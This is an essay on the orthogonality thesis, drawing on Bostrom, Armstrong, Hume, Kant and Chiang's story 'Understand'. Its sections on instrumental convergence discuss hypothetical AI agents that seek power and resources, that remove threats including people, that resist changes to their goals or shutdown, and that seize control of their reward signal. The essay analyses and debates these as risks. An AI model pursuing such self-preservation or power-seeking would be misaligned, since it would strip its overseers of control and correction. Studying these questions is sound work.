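# Does greater intelligence lead to better or worse ends? The orthogonality question in philosophy and speculative fiction

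## What the question asks

The orthogonality question is whether an agent's intelligence has any bearing on what that agent wants. The name comes from geometry, where two axes are orthogonal if they are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. Philosophers began using the word for intelligence and goals in 2012, mainly when discussing artificial minds. But the question applies equally to people, and science fiction writers were exploring it decades earlier through characters whose intelligence is raised far above the human range by an experiment.

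Leon Greco, the narrator of Ted Chiang's story "Understand", is a character of this kind. After Greco falls through ice, nearly drowns and suffers brain damage, doctors give him an experimental treatment, hormone K, hoping to restore his lost abilities. It makes him far more intelligent than he was before the accident. *Notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* describes how the CIA then tries to press him into service as a strategist. He escapes, obtains a fourth dose, and finds that he wants to comprehend ever larger patterns in the world, more than he has ever wanted anything. No human brain can sustain the mind he wants, so he plans to release a burst of scientific and technical breakthroughs that will get him something better than a brain, whatever the risk to everyone else. The authorities treat him as a murderous escaped patient. Reynolds, another patient who has had the same treatment but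 wants to use his powers to improve the world, kills him.

Whether hormone K made Greco's ends worse depends partly on the story and partly on what one means by some ordinary words.

### Intelligence, goals and a culture's ends

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still plan flawlessly and so count as highly intelligent, whatever else is wrong with him. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, narrows the idea further and prefers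 to speak of efficiency, meaning how well an agent reaches its goals in varied situations, regardless of what goes on inside it.

Other people define intelligence more broadly, often merging it with wisdom. *Architectural Wisdom*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes intelligence, which works within an accepted goal, from wisdom, which governs that work, though it concedes that the boundary is not sharp. Anyone who counts this kind of wisdom as part of intelligence will conclude that intelligence improves an agent's ends, but that conclusion follows from the definition alone.

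A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something the agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. Greco plants a worm in a government computer so that his pursuers cannot get a photograph of him. The worm helps him stay free, and he wants to stay free so that he can go on learning, which he wants for its own sake. The test for telling the two kinds of goal apart is what the agent would give up. As Armstrong notes, an AI that cooperates only because it benefits from cooperating would stop once it no longer benefited. An agent's behavior is therefore poor evidence of its final goals. It is even weaker evidence because of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines one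 version of this claim, that most possible final goals would give an instrumentally rational agent some tendency to seek power.

*A culture's ends* are the goals and moral limits that most members of the agent's society accept and teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Morality* calls this morality in the descriptive sense, meaning the code a group actually puts forward, which an anthropologist could record without endorsing it. Manners and law overlap with such a code but are distinct from it. According to the entry, a large, mixed society may also have no single code that everyone ranks highest. A member of a strict religious minority may defy the surrounding society while conforming perfectly to the congregation, so saying that someone has broken with "the culture" is vague unless one names the group.

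### Three questions that people run together

The possibility question is whether a brilliant agent with alien or vicious ends could exist at all. The *orthogonality thesis* answers that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. Arbital's wiki article *Orthogonality Thesis* explains how modest this claim is. The possible designs for an AI include some that would make it care only about paperclips and others that would make it nice, but this implies nothing about which of them anybody will build.

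The tendency question is whether greater intelligence tends to change an agent's ends, and in which direction. The question covers two processes. An agent's goals might shift as it becomes more intelligent, or each agent's goals might stay the same while competition eliminates the agents with the wrong ones. Greco's case is unclear even if we consider only the first, simpler process. The *Notes* point out that he was solitary and scornful of his professors long before the drug, so perhaps hormone K made him better able to pursue an ambition he already had, without changing his goals.

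People can easily mistake a claim about what is possible for a claim about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, polled readers on what the thesis implies about the link between intelligence and final goals, and 14 of 16 answered that there is no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded version of the poll, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility instead. The samples are tiny, and some of the 14 may have meant only that neither intelligence nor goals logically implies the other. Still, the two readings are very different. A commenter on the post, borrowing a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, notes that engineers could in principle build cars to serve any goal, but that this fact is nearly useless for predicting what cars will be like. Jessica Taylor makes the same distinction in *The Obliqueness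 Thesis*, in which some pairings of mind and goal may exist in the mathematical sense yet be far less likely than others.

The post also distinguishes two kinds of tendency. With *convergence*, the goals of more intelligent agents become more alike and so easier to predict. With *correlation*, their goals move in some direction on average but may stay scattered. If Greco and Reynolds were real, their equal gifts and incompatible aims would count against strict convergence, but they would be compatible with the view that most enhanced people would turn out like Reynolds.

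That leaves the value question, whether the results are good. It is separate from the question of ends because a kind person with great powers can still make a catastrophic mistake. One can even ask it without mentioning anyone's goals. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats general intelligence as an evolutionary trait and observes that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth have done without it, while the one species that has it now generates threats to its own existence. The paper concludes that the value of intelligence is an open empirical question that people habitually treat as settled, not that intelligence is harmful.

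### Better by whose standard

Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who fought them may have had good reasons, since the machines were about to make their skills worthless. Bostrom uses this case to show that whether a change is good depends on the standpoint from which one judges it. The same is true of a change in someone's mind, which one can judge by the culture's standard, the agent's own, or one independent of both.

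Greater intelligence usually helps by the agent's own standard, because better planning makes most goals easier to reach. There are exceptions, such as an agent who values being ignorant of something. The question is harder when enhancement changes the agent's goals, because the agent may judge the result differently before and after the change. After the treatment, Greco sees his earlier loves and anxieties as the infatuations of a child. Before it, he might well have considered the later Greco ruined, since he is bored by his friends and plans to upend the world.

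The culture's standard gives a clearer answer, but an odd one. In the textbook chapter *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, Rachels and Rachels (2019) ask what would follow if a society's code were the only measure of right and wrong. Nobody could then criticise the code of their own society. A resident of India who wondered whether the caste system was just would only need to check whether it matched the prevailing code. They allow that a campaigner could still ask a society to live up to the ideals it already has. But a campaigner who challenged the ideals themselves would be in the wrong, as would every other dissenter, including those whom later generations admire.

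The table sets out the cases, with "right" and "wrong" judged by an independent standard.

| | Agent conforms | Agent departs |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is right | Does well by both standards: an honest citizen of a decent society | Does badly by both: a murderer in that society |
| Culture is wrong | Does well by the culture's standard and badly by the independent one: a diligent official in a slave state | Does badly by the culture's standard. May do well by the independent one (an abolitionist) or badly (a bandit who robs slaves and owners alike) |

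An abolitionist and a bandit both break with their culture, so its standard cannot distinguish between them. Evidence that clever people break with their societies would therefore not, by itself, favour any view about whether intelligence improves values. Conformity is not a reliable sign of good values either. The few scientists whom Armstrong lists as having shown genuinely evil behaviour include Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who opposed his society and posted bombs to strangers, but also Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme for his government.

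Only an independent standard can sort these cases, and philosophers dispute whether there is one. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Others appeal to a code that all rational people would put forward under suitable conditions. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, think that the actual codes of societies and individuals are the only moralities there are. The variety of those codes does not prove relativism. As Rachels and Rachels remark, societies have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth, and some of them were mistaken. But that reply shows only that an independent standard could exist. Even if one does, the morally best conduct for a superior mind might not be friendly to humans at all. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* therefore distinguishes moral conduct from conduct that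 is friendly to humans.

### Capability and agreement

A made-up example brings the pieces together. Its figures are purely illustrative and come from no study. Suppose that

result = capability × agreement with the chosen standard

where agreement runs from −1, for an agent whose every success counts against the standard, to +1, for one whose every success counts in its favour. Take someone slightly at odds with the standard, at −0.1, and raise their capability tenfold.

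| | Capability | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before enhancement | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| After, with agreement unchanged | 20 | −0.1 | −2 |
| After, with agreement higher | 20 | +0.2 | +4 |
| After, with agreement lower | 20 | −0.5 | −10 |

If a result is scored by multiplying an agent's capability by how far its goals agree with a moral standard, greater capability makes the result larger, and agreement determines whether it is positive or negative. The choice of standard matters as much as capability or agreement. An abolitionist whose goals score −0.5 by the code of a slave society might score +0.5 by an independent standard, so at a capability of 20, the same life's work would score −10 or +10.

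The sum is too simple in at least two ways. First, it treats agreement as fixed while capability grows, so an agent with a harmless, irrelevant aim would score zero however powerful it became. But Bostrom argues that a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats, including people. Its agreement with human welfare would fall as its growing powers gave it new means to do so. Second, the sum treats the two quantities as separable. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), they are not separable in living things, where knowledge and values evolved together in the service of survival and growth, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

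Four views of the orthogonality question differ over the agreement column. On the *independence view*, intelligence puts little or no limit on what an agent finally wants, so a capability of 20 could come with any agreement figure. On the *improvement view*, greater intelligence tends to make an agent's values wider or more correct, so a change like +0.2 is to be expected. On the *drift view*, values do change but not towards morality in particular, so −0.5 is as unsurprising as +0.2. On the *harm view*, greater intelligence does more harm than good unless motives improve with it, as in the move from −0.2 to −2.

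Someone who accepts independence as a claim about what is possible can also accept any of the other three views as a claim about what usually happens. For example, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) does not dispute that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but argues that competition among self-improving agents favours goals that promote intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips. Independence conflicts with improvement and drift only if it means that intelligence and goals have no relationship at all. Improvement and drift do contradict each other when applied to the same agents and judged by the same standard, though one might be true of people and the other of machines.

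Enhancement can improve an agent's values and still make the result worse. If it halves the disagreement in the example, moving agreement from −0.1 to −0.05, while capability rises from 2 to 20, the result falls from −0.2 to −1. At that level of capability, agreement would have to reach −0.01 just to keep the harm the same.

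## The case that intelligence and final goals are independent

The independence view is much older than computers. Its classic statement is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argues that reason by itself can neither move anyone to act nor hold anyone back. He concludes that reason and passion never struggle against each other, although moralists had long described virtue as a struggle that reason ought to win.

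### Reason and the passions

Some reasoning deals with abstract relations, as in mathematics, and some with causes and effects. Neither kind motivates anyone on its own. A merchant adds up what he owes to find out how much money he will need, but he does so because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Similarly, people are attracted to pleasure and averse to pain, and reasoning about causes extends the attraction or aversion to whatever would cause the pleasure or pain. Someone who cared about neither the cause nor the effect would not be moved by learning that one produces the other.

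Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either, since only a contrary impulse can do that and reason supplies none. He concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." He also argues that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world and so cannot be false. Being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, a condition that cannot contradict any truth. Someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger is therefore making no error of reasoning.

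Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not work. The fault then lies in the judgement, and correcting the judgement removes the desire. I may long for a fruit because I think it delicious, he writes, but my longing stops once you convince me that it is not. Greater intelligence ought to correct many such mistakes. Suppose a farmer hates his neighbour for poisoning his well. If he were cleverer, he might trace the foul water to a leaking cesspit and stop hating his neighbour. But if he simply enjoys the neighbour's misery, his desire rests on no mistake that intelligence could correct, and a cleverer version of him would only be better at causing that misery. So even if Hume is right, greater intelligence could change much of what a person wants, and an onlooker could easily mistake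 this for a change in final goals.

Hume argues that some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason, which also stirs little emotion. This is his reply to the objection that thoughtful people seem to let reason guide them. When a woman controls her temper, on his account, she is acting on a calm desire instead of a violent one. If he is right, a scholar's gentleness is evidence that the scholar has gentle desires, but not that scholarship makes people gentle. The reply is suspect, though, because any motive that looks like reason could be redescribed as a calm desire, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

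Many philosophers reject Hume's theory of motivation, including moral realists who think that understanding a moral truth could by itself move a person to act. The modern orthogonality thesis therefore needs arguments that don't depend on Hume's theory.

### Bostrom's thesis without Hume

Bostrom begins by observing that people have met only a few kinds of mind. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem very different, but their brains would look almost identical side by side, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. People who know only human minds tend to project human motives onto any intelligent being. Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who recalls pulp magazine covers on which monstrous aliens carry off women in torn dresses, as if a creature that evolved separately would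 find human women attractive. An artificial mind could be stranger than any alien, because evolution would at least have given the alien some concern with food, injury or offspring. A machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

These examples do not prove the thesis, but they weaken the intuition against it. Bostrom then pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or the processing power to connect that goal with its decisions, and a goal that never affects any decision is hardly the agent's goal. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

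Limits on memory and processing prevent agents without much intelligence from having elaborate values. A snail, for example, cannot want fair trials. But these limits do not rule out a highly intelligent agent with crude values. Humane values require some intelligence, but ordinary people already have enough, and the limits give no reason to think that having far more would improve an agent's values.

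Bostrom has to answer the argument that enough intelligence would bring knowledge of what is right, that this knowledge would bring a motive to do it, and that the motive would govern what the agent does. Hume denies that knowledge brings a motive. Bostrom offers three ways the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong about that.

One defence is that an agent's other standing desires might be strong enough to override its moral motive, as happens when people sincerely believe they ought to stop smoking but continue anyway. This defence slightly weakens the thesis. An agent with even a weak moral motive does not have paperclips as its *only* final goal, so the thesis would hold for what the agent mainly wants and does, rather than for everything it wants.

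Another possibility is that a mind never forms the motivating belief. It could know all of physics, and every society's moral code as a fact about that society, without judging that anything is right. This defence is probably the most important, because an opponent must then explain how skill at planning would lead to moral belief.

The last defence is that a system might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and yet reliably steer the world towards some outcome. A chess program is a limited example, since it steers towards checkmate even though it is debatable whether it believes anything. This defence is more speculative because nobody knows whether so alien a system could be generally intelligent.

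Bostrom uses Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays to show that a preference can be irrational without showing a lack of intelligence. Hume would not even call the preference unreasonable, since it rests on no false belief and is just "a bare fact" about the man. Bostrom's point holds either way, and he applies the same reasoning to morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and necessarily be motivated by, an agent might excel at prediction and planning but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires.

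Bostrom may seem to win by definition, since intelligence that is only skill at finding means does not include goodness. He defines it narrowly because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a system that falls short of some philosophical ideal of reason could still have enormous effects. This is a fair answer to anyone who hopes to settle the matter by defining intelligence more broadly. But an opponent might instead hold that no agent could become very good at planning without also coming to see moral reasons. Against that opponent, Bostrom has only described an agent that plans well without seeing moral reasons, and he needs some argument that such an agent is possible.

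### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong tries to supply one. He first concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and excludes the goals that make it false. Some of these refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. Another example relies on Kurt Gödel's discovery that any sufficiently rich, consistent formal system has true statements it cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the statement that a smarter version of itself could not prove, so becoming smarter would put the goal out of reach. Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that the agent could hardly function, such as one that took five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check each time.

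He claims only that an agent could exist with each combination of intelligence and goals, not that one agent's intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. Since anyone can make an agent less intelligent, he needs to argue only for highly intelligent agents. His restricted thesis is that such agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from those he has excluded. For agents that humans could build, he thinks his arguments make this thesis more likely but do not prove it. In that case, he sets out to prove only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little.

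The argument starts from an ideal. AIXI is a mathematical description of a perfect learning agent, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It receives observations of the world together with a number, its reward, and it acts so as to make its total future reward as large as possible. Since it does not know what sort of world it inhabits, it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives more weight to shorter ones. Somewhat simplified, it scores each plan like this:

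score of a plan = sum, over all programs that fit the evidence, of 2^(−length of program) × total reward the program predicts from the plan

AIXI then follows the plan with the highest score. Each extra binary digit in a program halves that program's weight, so AIXI favors simple explanations. The formula does not depend on what earns the reward, and the calculation would be the same for patients cured or grains of sand counted. Up to a finite constant, no other agent does better at collecting reward, so at the theoretical extreme the best possible intelligence can be given any measurable goal. However, AIXI pursues the reward number itself, so it might do better by seizing control of that number than by curing patients.

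Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation, and the known approximations need absurd amounts of computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines a being like AIXI, with some goal G, whose task is to design an agent that could run in our world and pursue G. If the being can succeed, such an agent is possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must accordingly believe that for some goal G:

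- no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world
- a designer with goal G and unlimited time, resources and intelligence would fail to make one
- a highly motivated human society, with vast resources and a million years to work in, would fail as well
- a rich society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so (Armstrong treats the society itself as an algorithm)
- the same is true of every alien society
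- no pattern of rewards could train an efficient intelligence to pursue G
- no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong, but he acknowledges that the later ones follow from the first and merely illustrate how strong it is. A good argument for the first claim would therefore establish the others too. Physics supports equally sweeping claims about perpetual motion. If no perpetual motion machine can exist, then even an unlimited designer could not make one, and humans and aliens alike would fail after a million years of trying. Those claims are true, and it is reasonable to believe them because a general law accounts for all the failures. Armstrong's list does shift the burden of proof to some extent, because it shows that someone who denies orthogonality needs something like a law connecting skill with ends, and cannot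 rely on the difficulty of one or two designs, but it does not show that there is no such law.

The thought experiment about the unlimited designer comes closer to assuming its conclusion. An opponent will say that even an unlimited designer cannot make something impossible, and the dispute is about whether the thing is impossible. The claim about a rich society has more independent support, because we can check it against history. Societies have put immense effort into tombs and conquests, though usually for honour, security or the favour of the gods, which are less alien ends than paperclips.

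*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues more broadly that classical decision theory assumes the separation of intelligence and values from the start, because it treats what an agent knows and what it prefers as independent variables. AIXI fits this description, since its formula leaves the reward unspecified. Armstrong acknowledges that the thesis is trivially true of an AI with a separate utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) that its makers can swap for another, so he also considers agents without one. An example with the separation built in can still prove that the separation is possible. But no one can make AIXI, because it requires infinite resources. An opponent can grant that the separation holds for such an agent and still suspect that the shortcuts that make intelligence possible with finite resources also tie it to particular values, as may have happened in animals.

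Armstrong first argues from human variety that minds we could realistically build could have many different goals. Humanity includes saints, serial killers, foot fetishists and conceptual artists, and if any human being has ever had a goal, an AI modelled on that person could have it too. To extend the range further, he points out that a person with a gun to his head will put all his skill into almost any task, and the gun does not make him less clever. Armstrong imagines the gunman and the hostage as parts of one machine, in which a simple component measures progress towards a goal and threatens to erase an intelligent component that does the work. He treats the combined machine as the agent, in reply to the objection that the intelligent component wants only to survive. He adds that a humanlike component would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

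Armstrong admits that the thesis looks most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process that produces such a mind might not be able to give it every possible goal. An opponent might claim that all human-designed superintelligences would converge on a few goals. Armstrong replies that "all rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible only because of its wording, and that the same claim sounds ridiculous when put as "all super-efficient algorithms would perform the same task". He adds that designers with an immoral aim would do everything they could to keep their AI faithful to it, and the opponent's claim is true only if all of them would fail.

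Armstrong's best argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligence that does nothing except answer questions accurately. If an AI of human ability with goal G were connected to an Oracle, it could ask which of its options best served G and act on the answer. Together they would amount to a superintelligence pursuing G. An opponent must hold either that nobody could build an Oracle or that nobody could put its forecasts to certain uses. The second claim is hard to believe, since a forecast of what will happen if someone opens a dam is equally useful to an engineer and a terrorist. The argument is less effective against the modest claim that a few kinds of goal are impossible for a superintelligence, and Armstrong says the same about his case in general.

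### How an indifferent agent does harm

Even if an intelligent agent could want almost anything, instrumental convergence gives us reason to doubt that most of its possible goals would be harmless. Almost any goal that extends into the future gives an agent a reason to stay in existence, so that it can keep working towards the goal. It also gives the agent reasons to seek better technology, greater intelligence and more resources. Bostrom shows how far this could go with an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, then build better instruments and count them once more. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but an agent with no other goal would carry on checking and acquiring resources to do so.

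Bostrom also describes limits to this tendency. An agent may find that expansion isn't worth the resources if it lacks efficient technology or has rivals as strong as itself. Even intelligence can use more resources than it's worth. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

None of these motives involves hostility. A brilliant engineer may have no interest in the villagers who live in a valley and no wish to hurt them, yet flood their homes to build a dam. In Chiang's story, Greco has nothing against humanity, but he is willing to expose everyone to the dangers of sudden technical upheaval because he wants a better mind. Indifference of this kind can do as much damage as malice, by the standard of his culture and by most independent standards.

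Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people infer far too much from this. He grants that power would help agents achieve many different goals, but denies that this shows they will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Most agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one useful thing. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

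Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove the inference mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021. They considered all the ways of reassigning the same rewards among the states an agent could reach, and showed that moving to a position with more options is the best choice under at least as many of those assignments as moving to one with fewer. A switched-off machine can reach only one state, so staying on is the best choice under most assignments. Thorstad responds by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can wander among forever but never leave. If a big enough Dreamland replaces the "off" state, the same method of counting implies that most agents will go there and stay. Either they really would, which gives us an easy way to make them safe, or they would see that Dreamland is no better than shutdown, in which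 case counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

Christian Tarsney partly defends the inference in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticisms. He considers an agent about whose final goals we know nothing, so that it is as likely to value any one outcome highly as any other. He proves that if one position offers such an agent every prospect that another offers, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the wider position. Suppose, for example, that the wide position offers three outcomes and the narrow position only two of them. There is a one in three chance that the outcome missing from the narrow position is the agent's favourite, in which case it will choose the wide position. Otherwise it has no preference between the positions and can toss a coin. It therefore chooses the wide position with probability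 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices for an agent with unknown goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent could be in either of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the best average result for two kinds of agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

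| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants the power to prevent a disaster, while the hard-to-please agent wants the power to secure a prize, and neither power is greater in general. This problem becomes less serious as an agent approaches absolute power, because the ability to bring about nearly any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. Tarsney's result is therefore more informative about an agent with a real chance of dominating everyone else than about one whose rivals are equally powerful.

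This partly answers Thorstad, because it better supports the claim that power is useful and shows that agents would sometimes give something up to get it. But Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and a person whose scruples keep him from robbing banks is not a random agent. An agent can also have power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, if a group of friends are ordering pizza and all of them would defer to any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. According to Thorstad, Gallow points out in *Instrumental Convergence?* that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered do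 not support its alarming conclusions. Indifference is dangerous, but how dangerous depends on what else the agent cares about.

### Protecting the goals one already has

Of the instrumental goals Bostrom discusses, *goal-content integrity*, an agent's interest in keeping its present final goals, bears most directly on whether intelligence changes values. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. In the standard example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want anyone to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it kind, since a kind agent would make fewer paperclips. The argument applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent will revise its instrumental goals as it learns more.

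If this is right, greater intelligence should make an agent better at protecting whatever values it started with, good or bad. Anyone who holds the improvement view or the drift view would then have to explain why a highly capable agent would let its values change.

Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might change its final goals. It could make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to deal with it. It might have reason to satisfy other agents' preferences about its goals. It might have a final goal of becoming compassionate. Or it might discard part of its goals because storing that part took more resources than it was worth. People hold their final goals even more loosely. Someone who decides to have a child may not care much for children, but may foresee loving this one for its own sake. An agent also has to foresee a change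 to prevent it, which is difficult for a patient taking an experimental drug for the first time.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to protect their goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to its current ends, and they argue that dropping a goal never violates this requirement. While the agent still has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it, and afterwards the failure doesn't matter because the agent no longer has that goal.

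A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. According to the critic, she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it now never will be. Southan answers that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and is usually rational, but that instrumental rationality does not forbid giving it up.

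Whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose that a machine can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, or can switch to baking cakes after the first day. If it judges all ten days by its present goal, it will not switch, because keeping the goal yields 100 paperclips and switching yields only 10. If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, it loses nothing by switching, and it would do better still to adopt a goal so easy that it could not fail. Southan rejects both descriptions of the argument. Still, an agent planning for a distant result has to compare possible futures by whether they contain that result, and Bostrom's argument holds for such an agent. The objection does show that whether goals are stable depends on how an agent is built, and that high intelligence alone does not guarantee it.

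### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents could exist, and Bostrom notes that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goals may be very hard to produce. He thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that valued nothing except the decimals of pi than one that valued human welfare, but one could accept the thesis and reject this judgement about engineering. Armstrong similarly notes that the teams who build the first advanced AIs will have particular aims, and will be trying to give their AIs goals from a small part of the space of possible goals. For these teams, the thesis is mainly a warning that they will have to work to instil good values, because intelligence will not produce those values by itself.

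We also cannot infer how common minds with strange goals will be from how many such minds are possible. Kindness would be rare if agents' goals were drawn at random from every describable goal, but parents, schools and evolution do not instil goals at random. Bostrom suggests that a digital copy of a human brain might keep the original's motives even after a great increase in intelligence, though the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them. An enhanced person would likewise start with the affections, grudges and moral training they already had. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with almost every highly intelligent person being good, and even with education and clear thinking regularly making people better. It conflicts only with the claim that sufficient intelligence makes bad ends impossible, which a single brilliant agent with bad ends would refute.

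## The case that greater intelligence improves values

In Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. Later philosophers have argued for similar conclusions from the demands of consistency, the habit of public argument, the existence of moral truths and the way minds learn. They all judge an agent's ends by a standard independent of its culture, but disagree about what that standard is. Some claim that a sufficiently intelligent or rational agent must be moral, others only that it probably would be.

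### Wrongdoing as a mistake

Socrates argues that people who seem to be overcome by pleasure have misjudged what is best, whereas most people think they can know what is best and still do something else. He gets his listeners to agree that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Being overcome by pleasure then means accepting a greater pain for a smaller pleasure. Nobody would do that if they saw both amounts accurately, but near things look bigger than distant ones. Suppose another bottle of wine would bring a drinker 3 units of pleasure tonight and 5 units of pain tomorrow. If the pain looks like only 2 units tonight, he opens the bottle. An art of measurement that corrected for distance would prevent this mistake, and Socrates considers this art a kind of knowledge. He also treats cowardice as ignorance, in this case of what is really dreadful.

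Weighing distant consequences accurately is part of intelligence even in Bostrom's narrow sense, so Socrates does not need a broad definition to get started.

Aristotle objected that Socrates' conclusion contradicts what we plainly see, since people do act against their better judgement. A follower of Socrates can answer that a smoker who knows cigarettes are killing him briefly loses sight of the fact as he lights one. Even if that is right, the argument shows only that knowledge would make people prudent. A tyrant might calculate correctly that he will enjoy life most by working his subjects to death. When Socrates' listeners agree that all actions aimed at living pleasantly are honourable, they overlook the difference between the tyrant's pleasure and everyone else's. Better measurement would not help, because the tyrant can measure his subjects' pain accurately and still not care about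 it.

### Morality as consistency

Immanuel Kant tried to show that reason obliges us to take other people into account. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that a rational agent must be able to will that everyone act on the same principle. A man who borrows money by promising to repay it, when he intends not to, cannot will this, because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them and he would get no loan. Kant also expresses the moral law as a rule to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means".

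Kant did not think that cleverness makes people good. He remarks in the same book that the instructions a doctor follows to cure a patient and those a poisoner follows to kill him are equally good as means to their ends, and that a cool head makes a scoundrel more dangerous. When he claims that a fully rational being would act morally, his idea of reason includes much more than skill at finding ways to achieve one's ends. His argument could therefore be sound and still not apply to an agent that has only that skill.

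The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to manage with less. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he assumes only that an agent acts for purposes and avoids contradicting itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* and a teaching handout, Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), break his reasoning into steps, which run roughly as follows from the agent's own point of view:

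1. I am acting for some purpose, and I consider it good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me.
3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other agents ought not to take them away from me, so I have a right to them. *(This is the disputed step.)*
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
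6. All agents with purposes therefore have the same right.
7. I ought to respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as my own.

Gewirth calls the conclusion the *Principle of Generic Consistency*. It is "generic" because freedom and well-being are necessary for every kind of action. A burglar who considers his thefts worthwhile needs his liberty, health and possessions to carry on. If he claims a right to these because he is an agent, he must grant the same right to the householder. Gewirth counts protection from theft as part of well-being, so the burglar contradicts himself whenever he steals. Since the argument does not assume he has moral feelings, it might also apply to a machine.

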